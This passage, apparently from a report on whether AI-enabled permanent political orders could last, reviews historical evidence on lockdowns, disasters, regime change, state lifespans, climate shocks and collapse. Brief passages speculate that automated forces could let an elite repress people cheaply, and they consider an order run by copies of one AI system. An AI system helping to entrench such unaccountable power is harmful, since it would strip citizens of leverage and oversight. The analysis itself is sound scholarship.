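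China is the more useful case for frozen orders because its government, which had extraordinary powers of surveillance, held to one policy while conditions changed. From early 2020 it tried to stop every outbreak with mass testing, phone-based health codes, quarantine and lockdowns. By its own count this worked very well, with fewer than 5,000 deaths recorded in mainland China by the start of 2022. After the much more contagious Omicron variant arrived, Shanghai, a city of about 25 million, spent roughly two months in lockdown that spring, and the government still kept the policy. By late November only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster vaccine.

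Chinese officials loosened some zero-COVID rules on 11 November 2022. On 24 November, a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped them, which officials denied, and protests followed in cities across the country. Strangers who had been living under the same restrictions saw the same news on the same day, which can help opponents coordinate. On 7 December, the government dropped most of the policy. The protests may only have hastened this decision, because reported infections were already at record levels and testing had drained local budgets.

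Estimates of the deaths that followed vary widely. The government reported almost 60,000 deaths in hospitals between 8 December and 12 January, excluding people who died at home. Hong Xiao and colleagues used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the first two months, with a 95% interval from 0.71 million to 4.43 million. Even the lower end is more than ten times the official figure. The wide interval is appropriate because university staff and retirees are not typical of China's population.

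Better forecasting might not have prevented this. In May 2022 a team centred on Fudan University in Shanghai estimated that an uncontrolled Omicron wave would kill about 1.55 million people, and that vaccinating the elderly would greatly reduce the toll. The government had seven months to act on this warning. In the terms used for rigid systems, only the policy was brittle, since the Communist Party stayed in power through both the lockdowns and the reversal. A defender of frozen orders could fairly count this as a success for the core, though it came with serious harm. Other governments with far less control over their citizens had vaccinated their elderly before reopening.

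### Which channels remain without human workers, taxpayers or soldiers

In Acemoglu's model, an elite that can repress people cheaply and reliably never has to redistribute income or share power. Automated forces would make this kind of repression possible, and automated workers would remove the pressure that labor scarcity puts on elites. Oil income already does part of this for some autocrats. Automation would go further, because oil states still need foreign buyers and human soldiers, and either can abandon them.

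Opponents of a dominant institution could still find a common moment to coordinate, but they would have little leverage once they did.

A shock could still divide the rulers. English landlords lost because each gained by breaking ranks, and a small group of people who shared control of the machines could face the same temptation if a resource such as energy or computer chips became scarce. A single institution would avoid this, provided that its AI agents all really served the same goal.

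Bad rules can also fail without opposition. Egypt's landlords faced no successful revolt, but their revenue still collapsed because the rules no longer suited a country with far fewer people. Machines could have maintained the canals, but another mismatch between fixed rules and new conditions could do similar damage. An AI could change the rents if the constitution fixed only a distant goal, but not if it fixed the rents themselves.

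Legitimacy might also survive if the founders wanted it to. A political order whose fixed core guarantees democratic decision-making would still have to answer to angry voters after a crisis, even though those voters could no longer threaten the order itself.

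## Natural disasters as triggers of unrest and regime change

Unlike the Black Death, an earthquake destroys buildings and leaves most people alive. *Earthquakes and Civil War* (Ahlerup 2009) cites estimates that El Salvador's 2001 earthquakes killed about 0.02% of the population and may have destroyed up to 29% of the buildings. Survivors can't use a labour shortage to bargain, because there are about as many workers as before and fewer places to work.

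Natural disasters can affect institutions by making rebellion more attractive to people who have lost their livelihoods, exposing a government as incompetent, or giving rulers a reason to take more power. Researchers have found some evidence for each of these effects. Much of their disagreement comes from studying different disasters, countries and periods after the event.

### Civil conflict

The tsunami of December 2004 struck two countries with long-running separatist wars. In Indonesia, where 168,000 people died, it helped end the fighting in Aceh. In Sri Lanka, where more than 30,000 died, the fighting eased for a while and then worsened.

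Early statistical work suggested that Sri Lanka was the more typical case. Dawn Brancati studied 185 countries between 1975 and 2002 and found that earthquakes made internal conflict more likely, especially when strong ones struck crowded areas of poor countries already in conflict. She attributed this to competition for food, water, housing and relief. Nel and Righarts (2008), in *Natural Disasters and the Risk of Violent Civil Conflict*, found a similar pattern for disasters in general, using data on 187 political units between 1950 and 2000. *Disasters may lead to civil war* (2009), a news item about the study in *Disaster Prevention and Management*, reports that a unit with one disaster was 30% more likely to experience violent civil conflict than a unit with none. Because civil wars are rare, the absolute increase is small. If conflict would otherwise have broken out in 2 of every 100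 country-years, a 30% increase would make it 2.6.

Ahlerup used the same raw earthquake records as Brancati, for 1947 to 2001, but analyzed the start and end of wars separately. Moderate earthquakes made new civil wars more likely. Strong ones made new wars less likely and existing wars more likely to stop, which fits the contrast between Aceh and Sri Lanka. His model compares the costs and revenues of rebellion. People who have lost their workplace give up less by joining the rebels, so recruiting them costs less. Very heavy destruction presumably also removes the money and supplies that a rebellion needs.

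Brancati had found more conflict after the strongest earthquakes, so two researchers using the same seismic records reached opposite conclusions about those earthquakes. They measured earthquake size differently, and very strong earthquakes in populated places are rare, so the effect of the worst disasters on conflict remains uncertain.

After a disaster, a state whose security forces remain intact may face terrorism instead of war. *Earthquakes and terrorism* argues that a medium-sized earthquake makes rebelling easier but leaves the state most of its power to coerce, so people turn to small-scale attacks. In data on 167 countries from 1970 to 2007, *Earthquakes, Hurricanes, and Terrorism* (2011) reports that deaths from disasters were followed by more terrorist attacks and more deaths from terrorism. This is probably the closest parallel in the conflict data to a dominant institution, which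 people could resent and occasionally attack but could not wage war against.

Omelicheva (2011), in *Natural Disasters*, doubted that disasters cause much instability. She started with a model from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research panel. The model classifies about 80% of cases correctly using only regime type, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities, and she added disasters to see whether they improved it. Her method resembles a medical case-control study. Azerbaijan had an abrupt regime change in 1993, for example, so she compared its condition in 1991 with that of three randomly chosen European countries that stayed stable until 1997. She did this for every episode of instability between 1955 and 2008, and repeated it with three different random sets of comparison countries.

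In one of those sets, each additional disaster multiplied the odds of instability two years later by 1.31. The figure was 1.51 for floods, 1.68 for storms and 2.38 for earthquakes. None of these results appeared in the other two sets. The results for floods and storms were significant at the 10% level, but she tested about thirty combinations of disaster type and human toll, and about three would reach that level by chance. Disasters that killed more than 1,000 people had no significant effect.

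Regime type mattered far more. The odds of instability were about 50 times as high in a partial democracy divided between rival factions as in a full autocracy, and 8 to 11 times as high in a partial democracy without such factions. Full autocracies were the most stable regimes, partly because one kind of instability in the data is a sharp move away from democracy, which a full autocracy can hardly make. Even so, her results suggest that disasters bring down governments that were already close to falling, and give little support to the idea that pressure builds up in a closed regime until a disaster releases it.

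### Democratic openings

Some disasters have weakened a regime's control without bringing it down. After an earthquake killed thousands in Mexico in 1985, the press criticised the authoritarian government's incompetence and corruption more openly than ever before. The ruling party had to recognise opposition groups, which then played a large part in the recovery.

Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone found that when poor rains cut national income in sub-Saharan Africa, democracy scores tended to rise afterwards and transitions to democracy became more likely. This fits the theory that a temporary crisis can force rulers to make lasting concessions. Lack of rain is a good natural experiment because no government causes it. But the result probably depends on how much of the population lives by farming, and global studies have found little or no political effect of drought.

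Rahman, Anbarci and colleagues (2017), in *The shocking origins of political transitions*, studied 160 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that earthquakes had two opposing effects. One pushed countries towards democracy, because citizens held the government responsible for the damage.

A single democracy score can hide changes that go in different directions. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) therefore examined separate parts of democracy in 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. It used expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), on scales from 0 to 1, and controlled for permanent differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. Freedom of association, civil society participation and freedom of expression were each about 0.02 higher in years with at least one disaster. Volunteers organise relief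 faster than officials do, and a government that cannot help people has trouble stopping others from helping.

Elections changed less clearly. The rating for clean elections rose by about 0.01, which was not significant at the usual level. The rating for whether voters choose the people in high office rose by 0.03 in one comparison, but among years with at least one disaster, it did not rise with the number of disasters. A disaster can make elections worse by disrupting voting, keeping displaced people from the polls and draining money from opposition campaigns, but it can also improve them by bringing foreign observers and a debate about what the government did wrong.

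A gain of 0.02 is tiny, and Rydén and colleagues found that the improvements were short-lived. They describe them as a window of opportunity. They also report a much larger gain in freedom of expression, about 0.23, in years when a government declared a state of emergency because of a disaster. It is hard to conclude that the declaration caused this gain, because a country is probably more likely to declare an emergency formally during its democratic periods.

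### Relief in exchange for obedience

The best evidence that disasters can entrench rulers comes from islands. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) points out that a hurricane hits only a small part of a large country but can cross most of Haiti or Fiji, so almost everyone there experiences it. Nobody can predict a year in advance which island a storm will hit. The paper compares changes in government from 1950 to 2020 between islands that had storms and islands that didn't, leaving out very small islands and giants such as Australia.

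They measured democracy with Polity2, a scale from −10 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). In the year after a storm, an island's score was about 0.7 points lower than it would otherwise have been, or 3.45% of the scale. A second estimate, based on wind speed, air pressure and the storm's path over land, put the drop at 4.25%. The effect lasted for six or seven years. The scores showed no such trend before the storms, and the effect disappeared when the team shifted each storm's date by ten years. The team also found no effect in landlocked countries or in countries with both a coast and land borders.

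Rahman and colleagues explain the result with a game that has two moves. The government first decides whether to pay for relief and whether to rule democratically or autocratically. The citizens then decide whether to revolt. In an example with invented numbers, the government loses 3 by paying for relief and gains 2 from tighter control. Putting down a revolt loses a democratic government 10 but an autocratic one only 6, because autocrats keep their armies better prepared. Citizens revolt unless they get relief.

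| Government's choice | Citizens' response | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| No relief, democratic | Revolt | −10 |
| No relief, autocratic | Revolt | −6 + 2 = −4 |
| Relief, democratic | No revolt | −3 |
| Relief, autocratic | No revolt | −3 + 2 = −1 |

The government does best by paying for relief and tightening its control. The citizens put up with the loss of rights because they need the help.

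The evidence that storms restricted political rights is stronger than the evidence for this bargain. Storms also brought in disaster aid, and years with more disaster aid had fewer political rights. But worse storms attract more aid, so the aid may not have caused the restrictions. Storms did not make coups more likely or change the timing of national elections, which rules out two other explanations. Polity2 scores often stay the same for years, so the average effect probably combines many storms that changed nothing with a few that preceded large falls, rather than reflecting a slight shift toward autocracy on every island after every storm.

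Repeated disasters may have a similar effect on democracies elsewhere. Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2024), in *Climate Change, Political Conflict, and Democratic Resilience*, counted the floods, storms, droughts, landslides and wildfires in 97 democracies over three-year periods between 1970 and 2021. They defined an episode of backsliding as a loss of at least 0.10 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy. When the disaster count was one standard deviation higher, the odds of backsliding were almost 1.5 times as high. Protest, repression and states of emergency appeared to account for part of the link.

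The effect faded in countries with incomes above about $17,900 per person and in those with capable administrations. However, when Beacham and colleagues compared the number of disasters with what was normal for each country, the effect appeared in rich countries too. Their main model doesn't control for permanent differences between countries, although a simpler version that does gave similar results. Recorded disasters and democratic backsliding have both become more common in recent decades, so some of the association could come from this shared trend.

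These findings are mostly compatible with the gains that Rydén and colleagues reported. They measured freedoms in roughly the same year as the disaster, when volunteers and journalists are busiest. The island study measured government a year later, and the study of backsliding looked back over three years. Rydén and colleagues also included dictatorships, which have little freedom left to lose, whereas Beacham and colleagues studied only democracies. A disaster could let people speak more freely for a few months and still leave the government with more power two years later.

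### Repression and the removal of leaders

Dictatorships do not automatically respond to disasters with more violence. In *Assessing the risk of pre-existing grievances in non-democracies*, Pfaff (2019) studied 871 sudden disasters in up to 112 non-democracies between 1976 and 2013, measuring repression on a five-point scale of political imprisonment, torture and killing. Repression was no higher when a disaster affected more people, and it was somewhat lower in the years after a disaster.

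She did find that repression increased where people already had grievances. It rose with the number of people a disaster affected if there had been an anti-government protest the year before or if income inequality had been high. This is plausible, since rulers have more to fear from people who have already organised. But inequality data were available for only 288 of her 1,958 country-years, and the result did not hold under a stricter definition of unrest. When she counted deaths instead of people affected, disasters were associated with better protection of rights.

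Other studies of repression are just as inconclusive. Reed Wood and Thorin Wright found that repression rose after disasters when they looked at all countries together, but not when they looked only at non-democracies. Jerg Gutmann and Stefan Voigt found that basic rights deteriorated after disasters but had already been deteriorating before them, so the disasters may have contributed little to the decline.

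A regime can also respond by replacing its leader. In *Climate Impacts, Political Institutions, and Leader Survival*, Smirnov, Steinwand and colleagues followed about 1,500 national leaders between 1950 and 2010. They used weather records instead of reports of damage, which avoids a common problem with the standard disaster database. That database includes an event if it kills ten people or prompts a call for foreign help, among other criteria, so a badly governed country can have more recorded "disasters" than a well-governed one with the same weather.

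Smirnov and colleagues found that drought had no significant effect on how long leaders lasted, and that neither drought nor heavy rain significantly changed the risk of coups and revolutions. Heavy rain did change how often leaders left by the regime's own rules. For a fully authoritarian leader, the chance of leaving this way by the fourth year rose from 9.6% with very low rainfall to 20.4% with very high rainfall. For a fully democratic leader, it barely changed, from 62.4% to 60.6%. These percentages come from a model that uses absolute rainfall, so they partly compare dry countries with wet ones. The pattern persisted when the researchers used departures from each country's normal rainfall, but the direction of the effect is more certain than the doubling.

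In an autocracy, a regular exit usually means that the ruling group has chosen another member to take over. The group replaces its leader to keep its power, which may be why floods lead to autocrats losing office but not to more coups. An order run by identical copies of one AI system would have no individual leader to dismiss. It could replace a failed policy, but angry citizens might not distinguish that policy from the order itself.

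### Two storms, in 1930 and 1970

Rafael Trujillo had been president of the Dominican Republic for less than a month when a hurricane struck Santo Domingo in 1930 and killed about 2,000 people. Even a critical biographer credited him with helping the survivors promptly. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees and let him take whatever steps he thought necessary, and he kept the country under martial law until 1934. By then he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground. Rahman and colleagues treat this as the model case of a storm autocracy. The emergency gave Trujillo legal powers and gave people a reason to accept them, though he might well have become a dictator without it, since he had come to power through the army and had already used violence against his rivals.

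In November 1970 the Bhola cyclone killed several hundred thousand people in East Pakistan, which a military government ruled from more than 1,500 kilometres away. Many survivors thought the relief slow and half-hearted. At the national election a few weeks later, the Awami League, which wanted autonomy for the east, won nearly all the region's seats, enough for a national majority. The generals postponed the opening of the new assembly and then sent in the army. The war that followed ended in December 1971 with the independence of East Pakistan as Bangladesh.

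Ahlerup lists the cyclone among the disasters that other researchers think helped to trigger a conflict. It was certainly not the only cause, since East Pakistanis had complained for years about their language rights and their share of national income. The Awami League would probably have won without the storm, but the cyclone gave voters a fresh example of neglect just before the election. The government's refusal to accept the result then left them without a peaceful way to address their grievances.

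### Could a competent frozen order benefit?

The two governments faced different storms in different countries, so the contrast between them proves little by itself, but studies of voters support the same conclusion. Shawn Cole and colleagues found that voters punish a ruling party for bad weather, but that fewer do so when the government responds vigorously. The political effect of a disaster therefore depends largely on the response. A frozen order that rescued people quickly, rebuilt their homes and shared out aid fairly might have more support after a disaster than before it.

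AI could help with several of the problems that make human governments fail this test. Omelicheva describes weak states where leaders give posts to relatives, officials steal relief money and political rivals block preparation for disasters. Loyal and capable machines would presumably do none of this. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters reward politicians for disaster relief, which gives politicians less reason to spend money on prevention. An order that did not depend on votes could also avoid this weakness of democracies.

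But an institution that can provide relief may have no motive to do so. In the storm-autocracy game, the government pays for relief because it fears a revolt. With the numbers used above, it stops paying once putting down a revolt costs less than 3, the price of the relief. Putting down a revolt would cost a dominant institution close to zero, so its citizens would get help only if its fixed goals included their welfare.

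Many of the rulers who gained from disasters did so by changing the rules. Trujillo's powers came from suspending constitutional guarantees, and a fall in an island's Polity2 score means its institutions have become less democratic. These rulers became more secure, but their constitutions did not stay frozen. An order whose core was obedience to a ruling body could use every hurricane to strengthen that obedience, but if the core was a bill of rights, each emergency would give the people or machines in charge a reason to make exceptions to it.

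These studies are not good evidence that disasters would bring down a government of loyal machines. Their data, like all historical data, come from states run by people, and most of the studies estimate the effect of only one disaster or one bad year. The findings on state capacity also suggest that such a government might cope well with disasters.

The reply is weaker on repeated disasters. Beacham and colleagues argue that a government able to handle one flood can run short of money, equipment and staff when several disasters come close together. Machines also need spare parts and electricity. Small states can make up some of the shortfall with foreign aid, but a world government would have no outside source of aid. The evidence since the 1940s also comes from a mild period, with no eruption large enough to ruin harvests worldwide for several years. An order meant to last a million years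 would have to expect a number of such eruptions.

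## Climate shifts and resource depletion in past societies

A drying climate or a shrinking forest can put pressure on a society for longer than a human lifetime. People may adapt well to the conditions they know and still leave their grandchildren worse off. Written records seldom cover enough time to track these changes, so much of the evidence comes from archaeology. Archaeologists can estimate a place's population more easily than they can work out the rules its people lived under.

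### Populations with many downturns

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison. It combines studies of 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, and identifies 154 population downturns over 30,000 years. The team estimated population changes from radiocarbon dates at archaeological sites, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. They fitted a curve of steady growth to each region's dates and recorded a downturn wherever the number of dates fell clearly below it.

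They scored each downturn in two ways. Let *b* be the population level at the start, *x* the lowest level and *e* the level at the end.

resistance = 1 − 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b*| + |*b* − *x*|)

resilience = 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1

Resistance is 1 if the population does not fall and 0 if it disappears. Resilience, which here means the degree of recovery, is 1 if the population returns to its original size and 0 if it stays at its lowest point. A population that falls from 100 to 60 and then recovers to 90 has a resistance of 0.43 and a resilience of 0.6.

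Half of the downturns lasted 98 years or more, and about a third cut activity by more than half. Populations with more frequent downturns withstood later ones better (resistance) and recovered from them more fully (resilience). Frequency accounted for about 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in resilience. Farmers and herders had more downturns than people with mixed or marine diets, so farming may have exposed them to more trouble and given them more practice at coping. The type of cause made no significant difference, although the cause was unclear in 65 of the 154 cases.

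Riris and colleagues speculate that downturns taught survivors about their landscape, strengthened the networks through which they shared knowledge, and prompted them to invest in infrastructure. But the team's measure of frequency makes the result less convincing. They divided each downturn's position in its region's sequence by that downturn's length. The fifth downturn in a region therefore scores 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 500. Shorter downturns score as more frequent and also have less time to become deep, so part of the link between frequency and resistance may result from this calculation.

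Repeated downturns may also have removed the groups that coped badly, without any group learning to cope better. Those groups could have died out or left, and if newcomers then settled the same valley, archaeologists would count the newcomers' remains as a recovery. An AI-run world government could keep excellent records of every past drought, but they would help much less if selection explains the pattern than if learning does, because selection needs many separate groups and a world government would be only one.

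The study also measures population rather than institutions. A region's population can recover after its chiefs, temples and laws are gone, and some populations may have recovered because they abandoned their old institutions. The team recorded whether cultural changes accompanied each downturn but did not select this information for their final models.

### Do states weaken with age?

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) analysed how long 324 premodern states lasted, with the methods medical researchers use to study the risk of death. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off.

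A state's hazard rate at a given age is the chance that, having reached that age, it will end in the next year. A radioactive atom has a constant hazard rate, because it is no more likely to decay after a thousand years than after one. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, a person's hazard rate doubles every six or seven years, which is why hardly anyone lives past 100. The chance of surviving to a given age is approximately e^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the yearly hazards up to that age.

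Suppose a state's hazard starts at 0.1% a year, climbs steadily to 0.8% at age 200 and then stays level. The cumulative hazard *H* is then 0.9 at age 200, and about 41% of states survive to that age. About 7 in 1,000 reach age 700, compared with only about 1 in 10,000 if the hazard had kept climbing at the same pace. With a hazard that rises and then levels off, many states can therefore grow more brittle while a few last for a very long time.

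Old states may keep weakening even where the curve is level, because the weakest may already have ended. If half of all states faced a constant risk of ending of 1.5% a year and the other half 0.3%, the average risk would start at 0.9%. After 200 years most of the fragile states would have ended and the average would be 0.4%, even though no individual state had changed. This sorting can only lower the average, so it cannot explain the rise in the first two centuries. The simplest explanation of the rise is that states do weaken as they age, and the curve may level off where weakening and sorting offset each other.

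Gaps in the records could also make the risk of collapse seem to rise with a state's age. A state that fell within a few years of its founding is less likely to appear in an encyclopaedia of empires, which would make young states look safer than they were.

Earlier work had found no ageing. Samuel Arbesman studied 42 ancient empires and concluded that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper about extraterrestrial civilisations, fits a constant hazard to the lifetimes of past human civilisations, with an average of 336 years, though it notes that the sample is not representative. *Theories and Models* describes Nassim Taleb's view that human ventures "age" in reverse, so that each year survived increases their remaining life expectancy.

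The newer result deserves more weight because it is based on far more states. The BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) reports that it also appeared in a second database of 291 polities and held when the team left out dynasties, which often end in family quarrels. The article adds that the populations of Europe's first farmers and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest recovered more slowly from shocks just before they collapsed. But Marten Scheffer acknowledged in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that researchers cannot tell from the lifespans alone why states weaken.

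Deciding when a state ended takes judgement. Kemp (2024) compiled the main set of dates in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* from reference works and expert opinion. An "end" can be the loss of government, writing and most of the population, or it can be a coup, a new dynasty, or Rome's change from republic to empire. He excluded 30 polities because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain, including the Papal States and the Venetian Empire, which both lasted for many centuries. Mixing these kinds of endings is a serious problem for studying collapse, but a less serious one for studying frozen orders, because their founders would want to prevent a change of constitution as much as a famine.

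Even if the risk of collapse stayed constant as an order aged, the historical rate would be far too high for it to last a million years. An average life of 336 years implies an annual risk of about 0.3%. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be below 0.00007%, more than 4,000 times lower. Defenders of AI-enabled permanence would reply that a dominant institution removes most of the causes of collapse in these data, especially conquest and coups, but it would have to remove nearly all of them to reach that level.

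### Volcanic eruptions and Chinese dynasties

Volcanic eruptions, like droughts, offer a natural experiment, and they leave traces of sulphur in polar ice that can be dated. A large eruption can cool the growing season and weaken the summer monsoon for several years. *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate causes* (Gao, Ludlow and colleagues, 2021) compared 156 eruptions with the ends of 68 dynasties in and around China between AD 1 and 1911.

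In 62 of the 68 cases, at least one eruption fell between ten years before the collapse and two years after it, with the two extra years allowing for dating errors. Eruptions were so common that roughly 44 of the 68 cases would have had one in this 13-year period even if they had come at random. To test whether chance could explain the higher number, the team scattered the collapse dates at random 10,000 times. The real dates had more eruptions near them than almost any of the random sets, and the odds of this happening by chance were about 1 in 2,000.

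An eruption alone was not enough to bring down a dynasty. No dynasty fell soon after Samalas in 1257, Huaynaputina in 1600 or Tambora in 1815, three of the largest eruptions of the past two thousand years. For the 25 collapses after 850, Gao and colleagues could also count wars, which they used as a rough measure of existing stress. Dynasties that fell after small eruptions had usually been fighting many wars, while those that fell after large ones had often been fairly peaceful. The Yuan dynasty fell in 1368 with no eruption around that time, after more warfare than preceded any of the other 24 collapses. The Later Jin fell in 946 after little warfare but heavy volcanic activity.

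We would expect this if a dynasty failed once its existing stress and the new shock together passed some limit, as in the example of the unbending order that stores up pressure. The correlation is moderate (−0.41) and is the strongest of twenty the team calculated for different lengths of time before collapse, although all twenty were negative. In years without a collapse, there was almost no correlation between eruptions and earlier warfare. Historians also disagree about 44 of the 68 dates, so the dates are less certain than the statistics suggest.

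Warfare usually subsided quickly after a dynasty fell. Gao and colleagues connect this with the "mandate of heaven", the belief that rulers who failed their people lost divine approval and that whoever replaced them had gained it. They suggest that collapse itself worked as an adaptation. Rule by emperors outlasted each dynasty and continued until the revolution of 1911, perhaps partly because people had an accepted way to remove a bad emperor while keeping the throne. Regular elections can similarly relieve discontent under fixed rules.

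Rulers sometimes survived poor harvests. In Egypt under the Ptolemies, the Greek dynasty that ruled from 305 to 30 BC, volcanic eruptions reduced the summer Nile flood that farming depended on. *Volcanic suppression of Nile summer flooding triggers revolt and constrains interstate conflict* links these eruptions to the start of revolts, sales of inherited land and the end of wars with the rival Seleukid Empire. The eruptions also preceded priestly decrees that reinforced the authority of the elite, so this dynasty, like the rulers who gained from hurricanes, responded to some environmental shocks by tightening its control.

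### Which societies coped

Similar climates have led to very different outcomes. In *Navigating polycrisis*, Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023) drew on a database of more than 150 historical crises, which they scored for consequences such as civil war, assassination and mass death. Some societies survived decades of famine and plague, while others broke down when the climate was favourable. England and France both suffered in the cold seventeenth century and had political upheavals in the 1640s and 1650s. Between 1789 and 1870 the climate was milder, yet France had a series of revolutions and England had none.

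The Ottoman Empire survived both a revolt by local elites and a drought in the 1590s that was probably the most severe in its history. By the 1630s, some regions had lost half their people or more. Hoyer and colleagues attribute the empire's survival partly to its irrigation and drinking-water systems and to its distribution of food and other resources to people in need. They also point out that the deaths and displacement relieved the pressure of a growing population on the land. Counting the empire as a success because the state survived would overlook these losses.

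At Monte Albán, a Zapotec city in southern Mexico, the institutions seem to have failed before the environment did. The city dominated its valley for more than a thousand years. In its early phases it had no obvious palaces, and rich and poor lived in houses of fairly similar size. After about AD 800 the elite built larger houses and put up more images of individual rulers, and the population declined. Nearby settlements grew at the same time, some of them in even drier parts of the valley, so many residents probably left because of the inequality as much as the drought. Scholars used to attribute the decline to drought and war. English serfs after the Black Death also gained by leaving. People under a world government would have nowhere else to go, so their rulers would no longer see people leaving as an early sign that something was wrong.

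The archaeologist Peter Peregrine tested whether societies cope better with disasters through wide participation in decisions, as disaster researchers tend to argue, or through strict social norms and strong enforcement, as some psychologists argue. In *Social Resilience to Climate-Related Disasters in Ancient Societies* (Peregrine, 2018), he compared 33 societies before and after 22 climate disasters, and those with more political participation appeared more resilient. He made a similar argument about the sudden cooling that began around AD 536. In Jehn's (2023) summary of the argument, participation makes a society more flexible in reacting to new conditions, and people with strong ties to their neighbours are more likely to help each other.

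If this is right, an order that kept its citizens out of politics would be at a disadvantage, but the evidence is thin. The sample is only thirty-three societies, and researchers have to infer participation from ruins. Scheffer said that in his data the type of constitution made very little difference to how long a state survived. *Political Regimes and Climate Change* reports no evidence that any type of regime is best at providing public goods, but argues that politically flexible states, which are more often democratic, are better at surviving extreme conditions.

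Both results can be right, because Peregrine asked how well a society came through a particular disaster, while Scheffer asked how long a state lasted before anything ended it. An open society might feed its people through a drought and then lose a war. If participation helps because officials learn about problems sooner, an AI-run order might get the same information from sensors and surveys. But better information would not replace participation if it helps because people work harder for a system they have a say in.

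### Specialisation in Greenland and depletion on Easter Island

Norse settlers reached Greenland around 985 and at first lived mainly off cattle, sheep and goats, near the limit of where farming was possible. Chemical analysis of their bones suggests that over the following centuries marine food, much of it seal, rose from about a fifth of their diet to as much as four-fifths. Riris and colleagues mention this as a well-known trade-off in which a narrow marine diet reduced the immediate danger from failed crops but left the settlers more vulnerable to long-term cooling of the North Atlantic.

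Suppose, using invented numbers, that farming fails one year in four and the seal hunt one year in twenty. A village that switches from farming to seals goes hungry far less often. If colder, stormier seas later make the hunt fail one year in three, the village is worse off than before it switched, unless it has kept enough livestock, hay and farming skill to go back. Each generation that eats well from the sea has less reason to keep them. The Norse hunted migrating seals together from boats, so a bad season would also have hit many households at once.

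The Norse settlers in Greenland's main export was walrus ivory, which they sold to Europe. James Barrett and colleagues found that the later tusks tended to come from smaller animals and from farther north, which suggests that hunters had depleted the nearer herds. The smaller of the two main settlements was empty by the later fourteenth century, and the last written record from the larger one describes a wedding in 1408. It is still unclear which change in the climate mattered most. Boyang Zhao and colleagues studied lake sediments near the larger settlement and in 2022 reported a long drying trend but no marked cooling. The settlers still farmed, and drought would have reduced the hay that kept their livestock alive in winter.

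The Norse changed their diet enormously while keeping their farms, churches and trade with Europe, so they are a poor example of people who refused to adapt. Their adaptation worked for generations but made them dependent on conditions that did not last. Late Tang China may have made a comparable mistake on a larger scale. *Hydroclimatic instability accelerated the socio-political decline of the Tang Dynasty* (2025) argues that northern farmers had moved from millet to wheat and rice, which tolerate drought less well. Floods and droughts then caused food shortages on the military frontier, which were one of several causes of the dynasty's fall in 907.

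For a long time the most famous story of resource depletion was that of Easter Island, or Rapa Nui. In the version popularised by Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005), the islanders cut down their palm forest, ruined their farmland and fell into war and hunger. In this account, a population of perhaps 15,000 or more crashed in the seventeenth century, before Europeans arrived in 1722.

In 2024, Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues published the genomes of 15 inhabitants of Rapa Nui (Easter Island) who lived between about 1670 and 1950. If a population crashes, later generations descend from few ancestors and share unusually long stretches of identical DNA. The genomes fitted a small population that grew steadily from the thirteenth century until the 1860s, with no crash in the seventeenth century. In the 1860s, Peruvian slave raiders abducted a large part of the population, and smallpox killed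 many of those who were left. Only about 110 people remained in 1877.

Fifteen genomes from Easter Island cannot rule out a modest population decline, but they show no sign of a collapse as large as the one in the popular story, which should have been detectable. The island did lose its forest, probably in part because rats ate the palm nuts. The islanders seem to have coped, partly by covering their gardens with broken rock to keep the soil moist. A society can therefore run out of an important resource without collapsing, and theories of brittle societies can no longer use Easter Island, one of their best-known cases, as evidence.

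### Does climate get too much of the blame?

Some archaeologists think researchers often mistakenly conclude that a drought caused a collapse because the two happened at about the same time. This mistake is especially easy to make when neither event has a precise date. Researchers are also more likely to study a place that collapsed than one where nothing much happened.

In *Bucking the trend*, Plunkett and Swindles (2022) studied a bog in the hills of northeast Ireland, where trouble would be expected because the land is close to the upper limit for growing crops. Pollen in the peat indicates whether people nearby were farming, because trees spread within a decade or two once farming stops. They used ash from dated volcanic eruptions to find the layers from around the time of the Black Death and the Great Famine of the 1840s. They found no lasting interruption to farming after either event,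 or after the climate shifts of the past thousand years. The community either escaped or recovered within a generation. The method could miss a short disaster, since each centimetre of peat covers about 18 years on average, and one small community cannot represent Ireland. Still, general theories of collapse rarely take account of places like this.

Hoyer and colleagues accept much of the objection but argue that climate does matter, acting through institutions, so a drought that does little harm in one century can be catastrophic in another. This argument risks explaining too much, because one can always find something wrong with the institutions of a state that fell. The evidence on volcanic eruptions and Chinese dynasties is a useful check, since the largest shocks seem to have brought down some dynasties that were not in obvious trouble.

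The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1911, supports the reply better than most cases because one state can be compared with itself over time. In the first half of the dynasty, the government used state granaries to get through serious droughts and famines without major unrest. Broadly similar shocks in the nineteenth century came with a sharp rise in violence, including the Taiping rebellion, perhaps the bloodiest civil war in history. By then corrupt officials and lack of support had weakened the granaries, a decline that honest and tireless machines might have prevented. But the population had also outgrown the farmland, and the examination system turned away far more ambitious men than the bureaucracy could employ. Full granaries would not have created posts for these men, who included the leader of the Taiping, a candidate who had failed the examinations five times.

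## Why rigid institutions fail

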